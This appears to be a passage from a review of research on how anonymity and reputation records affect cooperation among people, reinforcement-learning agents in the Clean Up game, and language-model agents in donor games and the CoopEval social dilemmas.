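| No names; they could pay 5 points to take 10 from their partner | 74.2% |
| ID numbers, with everyone's past choices | 81.5% |

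Showing students their group's full history did not change cooperation when the choices had no names attached. Adding identities raised cooperation by more than 20 percentage points. The option to punish an anonymous partner had much of the same effect. Cooperation was 74.2 percent with punishment and 81.5 percent with identities, a difference that was not statistically significant. People paid to punish even though a selfish player never would under these rules, since defecting in later rounds costs less. Camera and Casari point to an earlier experiment by Fehr and Gächter with changing partners, where people punished just as much toward the end of the game as before.

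The choices students made also suggest why identities helped. Students mostly defected against the particular people who had defected against them, and tended to ignore how a partner had treated others. This is direct reciprocity, so the drop from 81.5 to 59.5 percent can't all be due to the loss of reputation.

### The same rules with different results

The anonymous students at Purdue cooperated unusually often, and their cooperation rate rose from 55 percent in the first two games to 67 percent in the last two. Camera and Casari contrast this with two other experiments in which randomly matched people could also have sustained cooperation. Players cooperated only 6 percent of the time in Duffy and Ochs's experiment and 19 percent in Schwartz, Young and Zvinakis's, and both rates fell as players gained experience. Duffy and Ochs used larger groups of 6 to 14 people, a lower chance of another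 round and payoffs that rewarded cooperation less, all of which make cooperation harder to sustain.

Such differences cannot explain the effect of anonymity in Kamei's *Endogenous Reputation Formation under the Shadow of the Future*, which used the same payoffs, group size and chance of another round with students at the University of Michigan. When everyone could see names and all past choices, the students cooperated 76.0 percent of the time, not far below the rate at Purdue. Without names, they cooperated only 33.4 percent of the time, and the rate declined from game to game instead of rising.

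Chance may account for much of this gap. Kamei ran only two sessions without names, and they differed about as much from each other as the two universities did. In the fourth game, students in one session cooperated 11 percent of the time and students in the other 54 percent. People in a session keep meeting new partners from the same pool, so a few early defections can affect what everyone expects. Since both full cooperation and full defection are equilibria, two similar sessions can drift toward opposite outcomes. Tests of artificial agents that learn from each other can have the same problem, so they need several separate populations for each condition.

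In a third condition, students saw their partner's ID number and how that partner had treated them before, but not how the partner had treated anyone else. They cooperated 61.6 percent of the time. Letting players recognise each other raised cooperation by 28 percentage points, and sharing their records with the whole group raised it by another 14. The second increase suggests that people use information about how a partner treats others, which the students at Purdue seemed to ignore.

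More information doesn't always increase cooperation, however. In a later experiment, reported in *Monitoring institutions in indefinitely repeated games*, Camera and Casari (2018) let anonymous players pay either to learn about their partner's past conduct or to create a public record of it. The players actively used both options, but they cooperated no more than groups without any monitoring. Camera and Casari conclude that knowing what others did is not enough to make a group settle on cooperation when it could equally well settle on defection.

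### Choosing whether to be known

In most of these experiments, the researchers decided who was anonymous. Kamei also ran four conditions in which students chose before each round whether to show their ID number. If they hid it, their partner knew only that they were one of the three other group members, and their choice in that round did not go on their record. Hiding was free in two of the conditions and cost 2 points in the other two.

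| | Partners see only their own past encounters | The whole group sees names and choices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperation when names are always visible | 61.6% | 76.0% |
| Cooperation when hiding is free | 29.7% | 57.4% |
| Cooperation when hiding costs 2 points | 67.0% | 72.9% |
| Rounds in which players hid, if free | 39.5% | 30.0% |
| Rounds in which players hid, if it cost 2 points | 3.3% | 2.9% |

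When players could hide their names for free and partners saw only their own past encounters, cooperation was about as low as if nobody had a name, even though players showed their names more than half of the time. The option to hide therefore reduced cooperation even in rounds when people didn't use it.

Part of the reason is that players who hid their names in this condition cooperated only 5 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent for those who showed them. In the first round, when nobody had a record yet, players who showed their own name cooperated with 65 percent of partners who did the same but only 36 percent of those who hid. Players who showed their names also had fewer good records to go by, because so many past choices were missing.

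Players who intended to defect had more reason to hide, so the 5 percent figure doesn't measure how anonymity affects a typical person. Students who had no choice about being anonymous cooperated 33 percent of the time. An experiment that lets agents choose their own level of anonymity mixes the effect of anonymity with differences between the agents who choose it and those who don't.

Hiding did less harm when the whole group could see names and choices. Students learned to show their names, and by the last two games they hid them only a little more than 10 percent of the time. Hiding was also less effective, because a player could work out who a hidden partner was if both members of the other pair showed their names. This was possible in 39 percent of the cases where someone hid. Such deductions would be much harder in a larger group.

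A small fee of 2 points almost eliminated hiding. This is surprising because defecting always earned 5 points more within the round than cooperating, so a player who paid to hide and then defected was still 3 points ahead. The fee also did not change the conditions under which mutual cooperation was an equilibrium. Kamei suggests that people may find an option especially tempting when it is free. A charge for each new name might therefore discourage the booking agent from using a new one for every reservation, even if the charge were smaller than the agent's gain, but artificial agents may not react to small fees as people do.

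People who intend to be generous often prefer to be seen. Engelmann and Fischbacher cite an experiment by Andreoni and Petrie in which people overwhelmingly chose to contribute to a public good that made contributions public rather than to an anonymous one. Being seen to give can bring material benefits, but they may be worth less than the donation. In another of the German experiments, students gave more help to group members who had publicly donated to UNICEF. Donors planted by the researchers got back only about a third of a mark in extra help for each mark they gave to UNICEF. They also got eight votes in a surprise election for a group representative, while planted players who never gave to UNICEF got three. A person might therefore value a good name even if it loses them money in the game.

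### How much cooperation survives

The surviving share makes these results easier to compare. The table leaves out the conditions where people chose to be anonymous, because those conditions combine anonymity with self-selection.

| Experiment | What players lost | Rate before | Rate after | Surviving share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zurich, recipients with a score | Their own public score | 74% | 37% | 0.50 |
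| Zurich, recipients without a score | Their own public score | 69% | 32% | 0.46 |
| Germany, first name used first | The link to the helping game | 63% | 44% | 0.69 |
| Germany, second name used first | The link to the helping game | 66% | 48% | 0.73 |
| Purdue | Names and everyone's records | 81.5% | 59.5% | 0.73 |
| Michigan | Names and everyone's records | 76.0% | 33.4% | 0.44 |
| Michigan | Names and records of their own encounters | 61.6% | 33.4% | 0.54 |

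Between about 45 and 75 percent of cooperation remained under anonymity, but this doesn't mean the same thing in every experiment. The Zurich experiment comes closest to measuring whether people help when helping can't benefit them. At Purdue and Michigan, a patient and entirely selfish player could have kept cooperating anonymously, so a high remaining share there doesn't show that people are unselfish. The German players could still recognise each other within the public goods game, which may be why their cooperation fell less.

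Cooperation also changes over repeated rounds. Contributions in public goods games tend to fall, so an experimenter who removes reputation and measures only the first round may find more cooperation than one who measures later rounds. Among the anonymous strangers at Purdue, however, cooperation grew with practice. A test in which each agent makes a single choice is hard to compare with either result.

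A surviving share of one half can also reflect very different individual behavior. In Zurich, a quarter of the students stopped helping completely, while others barely changed. A language model that helps half as often in every anonymous trial would match the students' average but resemble few of them. It is therefore worth comparing the variation between people and between models or runs, as well as the averages.

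Estimates of how often anonymous students cooperate under the same rules differ most between Purdue (59.5 percent) and Michigan (33.4 percent). An artificial agent that cooperated 45 percent of the time in this game would look less cooperative than people by the Purdue estimate and more cooperative by the Michigan one.

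## Removing identity: the Clean Up experiment with people and learning agents

The experiments with students mostly gave people a simple choice of whether to pay. In Clean Up, players also have to work out how to cooperate, because somebody has to walk to the river, clean it and get back to the orchard while there are apples left to pick. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups* (McKee, Hughes and colleagues, 2021) first reported an experiment in which 120 people and two populations of 120 reinforcement-learning agents played this game with and without identities. Hughes and colleagues published a revised account in 2025. Anonymity reduced cooperation among both people and agents, but the reduction was larger among the agents.

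### What a player gains by cleaning

The five players share a map of 23 by 16 squares. Pollution in the river slows apple growth. In the version for people, apples grow at full speed while less than 30 percent of the river is polluted, at half speed at 45 percent, and not at all above 60 percent. In the agents' version, any pollution slows the apples, and they stop growing at 32 percent. People earned half a penny for each apple.

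Hughes and colleagues used the results from people to check that the game is a social dilemma. They counted a player as a cleaner if that player cleaned on at least 76 of the 2,000 time steps in an episode. When all five players were cleaners, each collected 372 apples on average, compared with 110 when none were. A single free rider playing with four cleaners collected 466, so a player did better by free riding when the others cleaned.

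A player who was the only cleaner still collected 150 apples, more than players in groups with no cleaner. Even a selfish person therefore has a reason to clean if nobody else will, unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, where a lone cooperator earns the least.

People may also have lost very few apples by cleaning a little more. Players who cleaned for one step more than their group's average collected about 0.97 fewer apples than the group's average, while groups that cleaned for one step more per player collected about 3.69 more apples per player. If one of the five players cleans for an extra step, the group's average rises by 0.2 steps, which should gain that player about 0.74 apples. The player also moves 0.8 steps further above the average, which should lose them about 0.78 apples, for a net loss of about 0.04. These are correlations, so the true effect of an extra step could be quite different,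 but they suggest that some cleaning would continue even among selfish players who couldn't recognise each other.

Players could also give up 4 points, the value of four apples, to fine another player 40 points. They could do this in both conditions, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of fines from that of reputation. Fines may matter, since anonymous students at Purdue cooperated much more when they could punish their partners, and it's easier to punish a free rider whom you can recognise.

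### What the players could see

Each person saw only the area around their own character, and on 94 percent of time steps part of the map was out of view. In the identifiable condition, every player had a different colour. Five coloured bars on the screen showed how much each player had cleaned recently.

In the anonymous condition, each person saw themselves in blue and the other four players in lavender, and only their own bar remained. They could still watch another player clean and follow that player while in view, but a player who had left the screen was hard to tell apart from the others.

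The 120 people played in 24 fixed groups, with seven episodes of about two minutes in each condition. Half the groups started with the identifiable condition and half with the anonymous one.

The agents received the information in the bars as numbers. An agent's level rises by 1 on each step on which it cleans, and 3 percent of the level fades with every step. An act of cleaning counts for half as much after 23 steps and for almost nothing after 100. An agent's reputation therefore measures what it has done very recently. It also can't carry over into later episodes, because during training the computer drew five agents at random from the population for each episode.

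The two accounts describe the agents' anonymous condition differently. According to McKee and colleagues, agents received no updates about cleaning by others more than nine squares away. Hughes and colleagues write that substantial noise corrupted the contribution data. The published results are identical, so both accounts presumably describe the same runs, but the difference affects how to interpret them. With a limited range, an agent in the orchard could miss cleaning at the far end of the map, whereas with noise it would receive a wrong number. In both versions, anonymous agents still had some information about the others, but it was poor.

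### A reward for keeping up with the group

Agents that care only about apples usually fail to learn to clean. Hughes and colleagues therefore added a second part to the reward, which compares an agent's own cleaning with that of its group:

r = r_e − α·max(c̄ − c_self, 0) − β·max(c_self − c̄, 0)

Here r_e is the reward from the game (mostly from apples), c_self is the agent's own recent cleaning level, and c̄ is the group's average. The expression max(x, 0) equals x if x is positive and 0 otherwise, so an agent incurs at most one of the two penalties at a time, the first for cleaning less than average or the second for cleaning more. The values of α and β varied slightly between agents, averaging about 2.7 and 0.18.

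An agent 4 units below the average loses 2.7 × 4 = 10.8, nearly the value of 11 apples, while an agent 4 units above it loses only 0.18 × 4 = 0.72. The penalty for being below the average is therefore 15 times the penalty for being above it by the same amount. The table shows these penalties in a group of five where each agent has a level of either 5 or 0.

| Agents with a level of 5 | Group average | Penalty for each cleaner | Penalty for each non-cleaner |
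| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.72 | 2.70 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.18 | 10.80 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | – |

There is no penalty if nobody cleans, so the formula doesn't reward cleaning as such. But once one agent starts, the other four fall behind it, and they can reduce their penalties by cleaning too. The penalty for not cleaning grows as more agents join in. Hughes and colleagues report that the penalties were small compared with the reward from apples by the end of training. They see the penalties as a nudge that helps the agents discover cleaning.

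They describe this part of the reward as a motivation to build a good reputation and base it on the theory of competitive altruism, in which people try to appear more generous than their peers. But under the formula, an agent avoids both penalties by matching the average and gains nothing from being the most generous group member.

The formula also doesn't depend on whether anyone is watching the agent. An agent that knew exactly how much the others cleaned would face the same penalties even if they knew nothing about its own cleaning. A person who cleans only to impress others would then have no reason to continue.

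### How much cooperation remained

After training, Hughes and colleagues divided each population of agents into 24 groups of five and tested every group in seven episodes with learning turned off. The table shows the average results per group and episode.

| | People, identifiable | People, anonymous | Agents, identifiable | Agents, anonymous |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steps spent cleaning | 396 | 337 | 422 | 299 |
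| Collective return, in points | 1,227 | 982 | 604 | 339 |
| Turn-taking score | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Territoriality score | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.58 |

The agents' episodes were half as long as the people's and their apples grew back more slowly, so it makes more sense to compare the effect of anonymity in percentages than in absolute amounts. Anonymous people did 85 percent as much cleaning as identifiable people and earned 80 percent as much. For the agents, the figures were 71 and 56 percent.

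Hughes and colleagues write that anonymity "destroys cooperation" in this game, which seems too strong for a 15 percent drop in cleaning among people. All the differences in the table are statistically significant. The test statistic, F, is the ratio of the variation between conditions to the unexplained variation. For cleaning, F was 199.4 for people and 1,090.7 for agents. Values this high mean the differences are very unlikely to be due to chance, but a small difference can also have a high F if it is consistent enough.

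The loss from anonymity looks larger when measured against a group that hardly cleans. Such a group earns about 550 points if its five players each collect 110 apples. Groups of identifiable people earned about 680 points more than that and anonymous groups about 430 more, so anonymous groups kept roughly 64 percent of the gain from cooperating. This figure is approximate, partly because fines may have lowered the scores.

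The F value for the agents also gives little evidence of whether another training run would produce the same result, because each condition had only one population. Testing 24 groups from that population shows how consistently its members behaved, but a second population could have settled on a different amount of cleaning, much as the two anonymous sessions at Michigan did.

### Taking turns

Hughes and colleagues also scored how the groups took turns cleaning, based on the order in which players entered the river. The score is 0 if one player takes every turn, 0.25 if only two players alternate, and 1 if all five rotate, with at least four other turns between any two by the same player.

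Identifiable groups had higher turn-taking scores, and groups with higher scores earned more. The territoriality score, which is higher when players clean in separate places, was lower in identifiable groups. Hughes and colleagues conclude that both people and agents solved the problem by taking turns rather than dividing the river into territories.

The evidence for turn-taking is much stronger for the agents than for people. Five players who enter the river equally often but in random order would score about 0.59 on average. Anonymous people scored 0.58 and identifiable people 0.62, both close to that average, while identifiable agents scored 0.75, clearly above it. This comparison may somewhat underestimate people's coordination, because the average score for a random order is lower when some players enter more often than others.

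In a statistical analysis, turn-taking accounted for about 47 percent of the effect of identity on earnings among agents and 29 percent among people. The analysis relies on correlations, and groups that earned more for other reasons may also have found it easier to take turns.

### Who lost a reputation

People experienced both conditions, so half of the groups lost reputations they had just been using. If those groups had been cleaning out of habit, they might have continued after becoming anonymous. Groups that started out anonymous might also have got used to free riding and kept doing it after they became identifiable.

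The order of the conditions made no statistically significant difference to how much people cleaned (p = 0.42) or earned (p = 0.63). They also cleaned about as much in the second half of the experiment as in the first (p = 0.62), though earnings may have differed slightly between the halves (p = 0.059). Only 12 groups played in each order, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Still, there was no sign of a tipping point like the one in Wei and colleagues' model, where cooperation might not return once it has disappeared.

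Each agent took the test in the condition in which it had trained, so agents in the anonymous population had received poor information about each other from their first episode. The experiment therefore shows that agents learn to clean less without good information about each other. It didn't test what agents that had learned to rely on reputations would do if that information were removed.

Hughes and colleagues could have tested this by moving the identifiable agents into the anonymous condition without further training. Because the networks would have stayed fixed, any change in behaviour would have come from the new observations alone. The agents might have kept cleaning out of habit, or behaved erratically because they had never encountered anonymous observations.

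### What anonymity took away

For people, the anonymous condition removed both the colours and the contribution bars. Players could no longer recognise each other by colour, and without the bars they couldn't easily tell how much the others were cleaning, even as a group. Either change alone might have reduced cleaning.

After the experiment, people rated how concerned they had been about what others thought of their cleaning. The average on a seven-point scale was 4.03 for the identifiable condition and 1.82 for the anonymous one. This fits a reputation-based explanation, though people answered after playing both versions and may have guessed what the researchers expected.

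Participants also paid more attention to the display when it showed everyone. About 94 percent said they had looked at the five bars, but only 33 percent said they had looked at the single bar. The five bars may have encouraged cleaning by reminding people to do it or by showing them how much cleaning was normal in their group. Either effect would work even on someone who didn't care about being judged.

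Two more conditions would help separate these explanations. In one, players would have different colours but no information about the others' contributions. In the other, everyone else would look the same, but a bar would show the group's average contribution. The experiment at Purdue suggests that showing the average would do little to increase people's cooperation, since students there didn't cooperate more when they saw their group's choices without names.

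The agents might respond differently because their reward depends on the group's average, not on who contributed what. An accurate but anonymous average would therefore restore the penalty for falling behind. If the agents' cleaning recovered while people's did not, that would show that the same drop in cooperation had different causes in the two groups.

The agents computed their penalties from the same contribution data that anonymity degraded, so the anonymous condition affected their rewards as well as the information available to them. They still had a built-in motive to keep up with the others, but they could no longer reliably detect when they had fallen behind. Programming a reputation motive into an agent won't keep it cooperative under anonymity if that motive depends on information anonymity removes.

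The anonymous agents had the same reward formula as the others and some information about their neighbours, so their 299 remaining steps of cleaning aren't a measure of selfish behaviour. Finding out how much of that cleaning came from the formula would require a third population, trained in the same environment but rewarded only for apples.

### Would other motives survive?

Researchers have found several other ways to make agents cooperate in Clean Up. Hughes and colleagues predict that anonymity would not affect these agents, but did not test this.

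One method gives agents a motive called inequity aversion by penalizing them for earning much more than the others. An agent that eats apples while others clean can reduce its penalty by helping them. Other methods reward agents for influencing what others do, or for being about as "nice" as the players around them. Hughes and colleagues argue that none of these motives requires an agent to know who is who. An inequity-averse agent needs to know how much the others earn, but not which of them earned it.

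The same argument also applies to the reputation formula, which uses only a group average and would work without names if that average were accurate. The reputation agents cleaned less in a condition that also made their contribution data worse, so a fair test of the other agents would have to worsen the information their motives depend on. Agents averse to inequality might stop cleaning too if they received only noisy reports of the others' earnings. If only the colours disappeared, the reputation agents might do as well as the rest.

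Hughes and colleagues include the agents in Baker's *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences* (2020) among those that anonymity should not affect. During training, these agents receive a share of each other's rewards. The shares change at random from episode to episode, and each agent has only an uncertain estimate of them, so it has to learn from another player's behavior whether that player is a friend. For the tests, Baker removes the sharing, so each agent receives only its own rewards.

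This kind of training led to cooperation in Clean Up, where the uncertainty did not matter. In another of Baker's games, however, the agents clearly used identities. Two of three agents, chosen at random each time, played the prisoner's dilemma while the third watched. The payoffs were the same as in the earlier donation game with c = 2 and b = 4. Each agent's identity was a set of 16 random numbers that the others could see, a pseudonym that lasted one episode.

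Baker then replaced one agent with a program that either always cooperated or always defected. A trained agent watched this program play against the third agent and played it only in the last round. The trained agent defected much more often against the program that always defected than against the one that always cooperated. Agents trained only for their own points did not learn to do this, nor did agents that knew the reward shares exactly.

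In a harder test, an agent first played several rounds with a cooperative partner, which then played against a program that always defected. Afterwards, the agent met both. It tended to cooperate more with its earlier partner, by up to 60 percent in some training runs, but the results were far from perfect. The agents learned to favor the earlier partner only if they often played against older versions of each other during training.

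Baker did not remove the identities, but giving each agent new random numbers in every round would easily do so. An agent that had watched two others play would then remember that one of them had defected but not know which one it was now facing, so it would have to treat them alike. The prediction that such agents don't need identities may therefore hold in Clean Up but fail in a game where they must choose whom to trust.

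### When names reduce cooperation

One later experiment did test reinforcement-learning agents with and without identities, and identities made cooperation worse. In *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* (Son, Hailes and Musolesi, 2026), 32 agents played the prisoner's dilemma for 200,000 rounds. In each round, every agent chose a partner based on the recent actions of all the others, then decided whether to cooperate.

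Agents saw each possible partner's last 1, 5 or 10 actions. In half of the conditions, they also saw each partner's identity number. Son and colleagues ran each of the six combinations 20 times with new agents, so their result doesn't depend on a single population per condition, as the Clean Up result does.

Without identity numbers, the length of the record did not significantly affect how often both players cooperated. With identity numbers and a record of one action, both players cooperated in fewer than 30 percent of encounters, significantly less often than without the numbers. When agents saw 5 or 10 actions, mutual cooperation rose above 50 percent, and the identity numbers no longer made a significant difference.

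Son and colleagues attribute the harm to differences in how much each agent has to learn. Few agents choose to play with a defector, so a defector mostly meets partners it has chosen itself, and it can do well by learning to exploit just one of them. A cooperator is a popular choice, so it has to learn to deal with many partners, including defectors.

If agents have no names, the cooperator can protect itself with a single rule: defect against anyone whose last action was a defection. What it learns from one defector applies to all the others. But if each partner has its own number, its network may learn a separate response to each one, which takes much longer and lets the defectors keep benefiting in the meantime. With a longer record of past actions, the agents rely more on what their partners have done and less on who they are.

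In an earlier experiment, *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (2019), agents learned to cooperate using a record of one action. According to Son and colleagues, the part of each agent that chose partners had implicit access to identities, but the part that played the game did not. Identities may therefore do little harm when agents use them only to choose partners.

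These results don't contradict those from Clean Up, because the two experiments removed different things. Son and colleagues' agents always saw a record of their partner's actions. An agent without an identity number was therefore not fully anonymous, since its next partner could see what it had just done. In Clean Up, anonymity also made the record less reliable. Agents can keep cooperating without names if each player's record stays attached to that player, and names are of limited use when agents have little information to connect with them.

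A name can also carry information unrelated to a player's past conduct. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) placed 9 to 25 language-model agents from up to five model families in two cooperative games and a reasoning test. When agents could see each other's model family, they split into factions and preferred to interact with agents that had the same label. The groups also produced 55 percent more text, on average, before reaching a decision.

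Nothing in the tasks rewarded these factions. They also formed when Del Giudice and colleagues shuffled the labels or replaced them with arbitrary ones, so the agents were responding to the labels rather than to real differences between the models. When the labels were removed, the factions disappeared. A family label doesn't identify an individual or reveal how it has behaved, so it can divide a group without making anyone accountable. Hiding everything about an agent's identity may therefore remove both a reason to cooperate and a source of division, and the change in cooperation will show only the net effect.

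## Removing or shortening the record of a partner's past actions

Son and colleagues' agents could cooperate without names because each still saw what its partner had done. Experiments with language models change this record directly. Records differ in length (how many of the partner's own past actions they show) and depth (whether they also show what the partner's earlier partners had done). In theory, depth should help because it lets donors recognise justified refusals. In these experiments, a little information about a partner often raised cooperation a great deal, but further information often lowered it.

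### A chain of past donations

Vallinder and Hughes ran one of the first such experiments in 2024 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o, which newer models have since replaced. Twelve copies of one model played the donor game for 12 rounds. The six with the most resources at the end survived into the next generation, and six new agents wrote their own strategies after reading the survivors'. Each model had five runs of ten generations. The agents didn't know how many rounds there would be, so unlike the selfish players in Zhu and colleagues' proof, they couldn't reason backwards from the last round.

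Vallinder and Hughes wanted to exclude direct reciprocity and report that no agent faces the same partner twice. That seems impossible with 12 agents who alternate between donor and recipient for 12 rounds, since each agent can meet only the six agents in the opposite role. But repeated meetings probably matter little, because an agent's prompt contains no memory of its earlier encounters.

They measure cooperation by the agents' average resources after the last round. Everyone starts with 10 units, and the average reaches 30,720 if all donors always give everything but only about 394 if they always give half. Each gift doubles and the gains compound, so the measure makes differences in generosity look much larger than they are.

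Cooperation grew over the generations in three of the five Claude runs. First-generation agents in those three runs gave away an average of 50, 53 and 54 percent of their resources, compared with 44 and 47 percent in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a group needs to start above some threshold for cooperation to grow, though five runs are too few to establish one. Gemini agents made weak progress, and GPT-4o agents became less generous.

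Donors usually see a chain of up to three donations, only the latest of which was made by the recipient. When Vallinder and Hughes cut the chain to that one donation, cooperation increased less among Claude agents and no longer increased at all among Gemini agents. The cut removed only other agents' donations, so donors saw as much of the recipient's own conduct as before.

Vallinder and Hughes suggest that donors may use the longer chain either to excuse a recipient who gave little to someone stingy, as under the standing rule, or to estimate how generous the population is. The strategies they publish fit the second explanation better. One Claude agent in the tenth generation based its gift on a weighted average of the chain, with 76 percent of the weight on the recipient's donation, 19 percent on the donation before it and 5 percent on the earliest one. Suppose Ada gave 40 percent of her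 resources to Ben. Under this strategy, she receives about 13 percentage points more if Ben had previously given 80 percent than if he had given 10 percent. A donor following the standing rule would instead judge her more harshly for giving so little to a generous partner. A GPT-4o agent similarly increased its gift if anyone in the chain had been generous.

Cooperation might also have grown for a reason unrelated to reputation. When a model rewrites the survivors' strategies, it may tend to make them more generous, whether or not generosity gives them an advantage. Vallinder and Hughes raise this possibility, and *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) points out that their design can't rule it out. The 2026 study adds a neutral condition to address the problem. A similar control in the donor game would let randomly chosen agents survive and test whether generosity still increases.

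### Giving before there is a record

Vallinder and Hughes never removed the chain of past actions completely, but it's always empty in the first round. An agent's first gift therefore shows how much it gives when it knows nothing about the recipient's past behavior.

| Model | Opening gift, generation 1 | Opening gift, generation 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40% | 62% |
| GPT-4o | 20% | 6% |
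| Gemini 1.5 Flash | "moderate" | "moderate" |

These figures come from one sample strategy per model and generation, so they only illustrate the trend. They also don't show what an agent would give anonymously, because the opening donor becomes a recipient in round 2 and its new partner will see how much it gave. A selfish agent therefore has a reason to give in round 1 if it expects others to reward generosity. By the tenth generation, new agents have also read advice from earlier ones, so a GPT-4o agent that gives 6 percent may have learned to expect little in return.

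Students in Zurich were in a similar position when they had a public score but the recipient did not, and they helped almost as often as when both had one.

### Six models and changing partners

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of getting newer models to cooperate. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Qwen3-30B, the older GPT-4o, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. Unlike Vallinder and Hughes, they mixed the models together. They also told each model to maximize its own points, which may have discouraged cooperation.

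The models played four social dilemmas: the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, the traveler's dilemma and a trust game. In the traveler's dilemma, two players each pick a number from 2 to 5. If they pick the same number, both get that many points. Otherwise, the player who picked the lower number gets that number plus 2, and the other gets the lower number minus 2. A player therefore scores more by going just below the partner's number, although their combined score is highest if both choose 5. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest more money with another, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns.

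In the baseline, each game lasts one round. In the fixed-partner condition, the same players have an 80 percent chance of continuing after each round, and they see their last three rounds. In two other conditions, the computer draws new partners at random for each round. In one, players see up to three recent rounds from their partner's record. In the other, the record also shows what the partner's earlier partners had done, and what those players' own earlier partners had done, within the same three rounds.

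The games use different payoffs, so Tewolde and colleagues put them on a common scale:

score = (average payoff − payoff if all defect) / (payoff if all cooperate − payoff if all defect)

In their prisoner's dilemma, two defectors earn 1 point each and two cooperators earn 2 each, so an average of 1.41 gives a score of 0.41. The table applies the same formula to each game.

| | Single round | Fixed partner | New partners, own record | New partners, deeper record |
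| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.10 | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| Public goods game | 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Traveler's dilemma | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Trust game | 0.09 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| Average | 0.072 | 0.587 | 0.321 | 0.227 |

Changing partners roughly halved the score even though their records were visible. In the traveler's dilemma, the records didn't help at all.

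The scores measure payoffs, which correspond to cooperation more closely in some games than in others. In the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, the score equals the share of cooperative choices. In the trust game, it depends only on the investor, because an investment brings in 20 points in total whether the other player shares them or keeps them all. A score of 0.67 therefore shows that investors invested about two thirds of the time, but not how often the other player shared.

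### Did good records earn cooperation?

Indirect reciprocity works only if players protect their own records and reward partners who have good ones. There is some evidence that the models did both, but they responded to good records in an unexpected way.

When a partner had defected in the previous round, models defected 80 to 100 percent of the time. They also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no history. Students in Zurich, by contrast, gave more help to recipients with good records than to those with none.

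The comparison is misleading because partners without a history appear only in the first round. By the time a partner has a cooperative record, a model may have met several defectors and come to expect more defection. The partner may also have cooperated last time but defected in the two rounds before. An experimenter could test whether the record itself reduces cooperation by showing a made-up cooperative record in round 1 or hiding a real one in round 10.

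Tewolde and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to sort the models' written explanations into 15 categories. Reciprocity, meaning rewarding or punishing a partner's past behaviour, sometimes appeared when partners were fixed but not when they changed. With changing partners, the models mentioned uncertainty about the other players in 58 percent of explanations. They also often mentioned trust or the aim of influencing what others would do later. A model may therefore have taken its own record into account without treating a partner's good record as something to reward, although a written explanation doesn't always reveal what caused a choice.

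The opening round supports this interpretation. In single games, almost all the models defected almost all the time, and only GPT-4o often cooperated. In the first round with changing partners, the models were only slightly hesitant to cooperate in the trust game, although no record existed yet. The prompt already stated that future partners would see the models' choices, which may have been enough to make them cooperate. The effect was weaker in the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma, where models other than Gemini still defected in 50 to 100 percent of first rounds.

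We can't tell from these results how much the partner's record contributed, because the experiment has no condition in which partners change but have no record. Going from the single game to changing partners with records adds future rounds, an audience and information about the partner together. If models scored 0.32 with changing partners but no information about them, the record would have added nothing. If they scored 0.07, the record might account for the whole increase. It would be useful to run this control both with and without future partners seeing the model's choice. Jung and colleagues test models that know nothing about a stranger's past, but only for one round.

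Direct reciprocity may also have contributed, because partners were drawn at random and could meet again, and the prompt showed each agent's number. In a sample prompt from Tewolde and colleagues, the agent is about to play Agent #10, which it had also met in the previous round.

The models could use a record when cooperating didn't require a sacrifice. Tewolde and colleagues also tested the stag hunt, a game in which cooperating is best for a player whose partner cooperates too. Out of a possible 5 points, the models averaged 3.67 in a single round, 4.96 with new partners whose records they could see, and 4.79 with a fixed partner. An inability to read the records therefore probably doesn't explain their difficulty in the social dilemmas.

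### Why less information sometimes worked better

Tewolde and colleagues also varied the length of the record and the chance of another round, but only in the prisoner's dilemma. The table shows the payoffs, converted to the same scale as before.

| Rounds shown | Chance of another round | Partner's own record | Deeper record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
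| 4 | 0.8 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.32 | 0.41 |

Records showing two rounds worked better than those showing three, but four rounds were no worse than three, so scores don't fall steadily as the record gets longer. The effect of depth is even less consistent. In the main experiment, the deeper record did worse in all four games, and the trust game accounted for nearly two thirds of the gap. But in this table, the deeper record did better when it showed two rounds or when the chance of another round was 0.9.

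Chance probably explains some of these differences, because Tewolde and colleagues repeated each combination only three times. With the deeper record, Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.89 points when shown two rounds, 1.09 when shown three and 1.80 when shown four. It's hard to see why exactly three rounds would be so harmful. A few early defections in one group could have produced this pattern, as may have happened in Kamei's anonymous sessions.

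Models also seem to have cooperated more when the game was expected to end sooner, at least if they saw only the partner's own record. A selfish player should value a good reputation more if the game is likely to continue. In this prisoner's dilemma, though, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium whenever the chance of another round is at least one half and everyone sees all past actions. All three tested probabilities are above one half, so theory doesn't predict a difference between them.

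The way Tewolde and colleagues calculate the scores may explain the difference. They ran a fixed number of rounds and gave later ones less weight, because a real game might have ended by then. The first round counts for about 30 percent of the score when the chance of continuing is 0.7, about 21 percent at 0.8, and 10 to 13 percent at 0.9. If cooperation starts high and then declines, the score will be higher at 0.7 than at 0.9 even if the models behave identically. With fixed partners, where cooperation may have been steadier, the chance of another round made little difference.

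The theoretical case for deeper records is weaker here than it first appears. Tewolde and colleagues prove that deeper records can support a standing rule whose punishments are credible, but the proof requires an unlimited history. With either kind of record cut off after a few rounds, they prove only that cooperation is a Nash equilibrium.

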